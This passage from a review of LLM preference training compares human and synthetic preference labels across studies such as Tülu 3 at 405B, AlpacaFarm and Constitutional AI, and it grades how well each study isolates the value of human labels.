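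Results can differ even between small models. When Ivison and colleagues added more mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training with a 70B reward model, the average score fell by 0.4 points on a Llama 2 13B model but by 6.9 points on a Llama 3 8B model. In the study by Djuhera and colleagues, Tülu 3's data ranked first on all eight models, but the ORPO mix ranked second on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback ranked second on the other five. On the 3B SmolLM3, training on the ORPO mix gave a lower score than SFT alone.

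Some findings do carry over to much larger models. Lambert and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Llama 3.1 405B, again with synthetic preference data:

| Test | SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 |
| Safety tests | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 |

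As with most smaller models, the largest gain was on open-ended requests. The safety score fell at 405B, as it had at 8B and 70B, but by less. The gains support the conclusion that synthetic preference data can improve a very large model, but there was no run with human labels for comparison.

There is much less evidence on human labels at this scale. OpenAI's comparison with written rules covered only safety, and no human raters judged the Claude 4 Sonnet assistants that Wen and colleagues trained. The Olmo 3 reasoning models learned from labels based on model size. So did the models that *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tested on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. These results show that preference pairs can be useful beyond ordinary chat, but they don't show whether people would have labelled the pairs better or worse.

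Task length could affect the choice between human and model labellers. A person can read and compare two summaries in a minute, but judging two attempts at a long programming task may require reading hundreds of steps and running the code. Agreement rates from short chats are therefore a poor guide to how people and models would compare as labellers of agent work.

### How the main studies compare

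The grades below measure only how well each study isolates the contribution of human preference labels. A study with a low grade can still be good evidence about something else, such as which public dataset to use.

| Study | What it varied | What else changed | Model size | Evaluator | Uncertainty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Preference stage added to SFT | More training and prompts, tuning, pretraining text | 175B | Contractors | 73.4% ± 2 points | Medium: whole stage, no AI labels |
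| Touvron and colleagues | Successive RLHF versions | Algorithm, prompts, reward models | 70B | Reward models, GPT-4 | No separate estimate for labels | Low |
| Lee and colleagues | Human or AI labels | Soft AI labels; different starting points for the summary reward models | PaLM 2 XS | Three people per set of answers | Could miss gaps of about 3 points | High for short tasks |
| AlpacaFarm | Human or GPT-4 labels | Little in the data | 7B | Same crowdworker pool as the labels | 5-point gap, about twice its standard error | Medium |
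| Xu and colleagues | Human or GPT-4o labels | Little when using the original human labels | 3B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gaps of 0.2 and 1.8 points, within chance | Medium |
| Ivison and colleagues | Whole datasets | Prompts, answers, size | 13B | 11 benchmarks | Many gaps near 1 point | Low |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Whole datasets | Prompts, answers, amount of training | 1B to 8B | 14 benchmarks | Same winner on eight models | Low |
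| Banerjee and colleagues | Human or synthetic data at equal cost | Prompts, answers, number of pairs | 7B to 8B | Separate judge model | Depends on the assumed price of labels | Low |
| Constitutional AI | Human or AI labels for harm | Instructions, answers, starting model | 52B | Crowdworkers told to penalize evasion | 8,135 choices about harm | Low |
| Mu and colleagues | Human safety labels or written rules | Reward model or direct scoring | About GPT-4 | Research team, automatic graders | Team judged 70 harmful and 283 harmless prompts | Medium for safety |
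| Wen and colleagues | Human or base-model labels | Base model supplied both labels and starting knowledge | Claude 4 Sonnet | Reward model based on Claude 4 Opus | No check by human raters | Medium |
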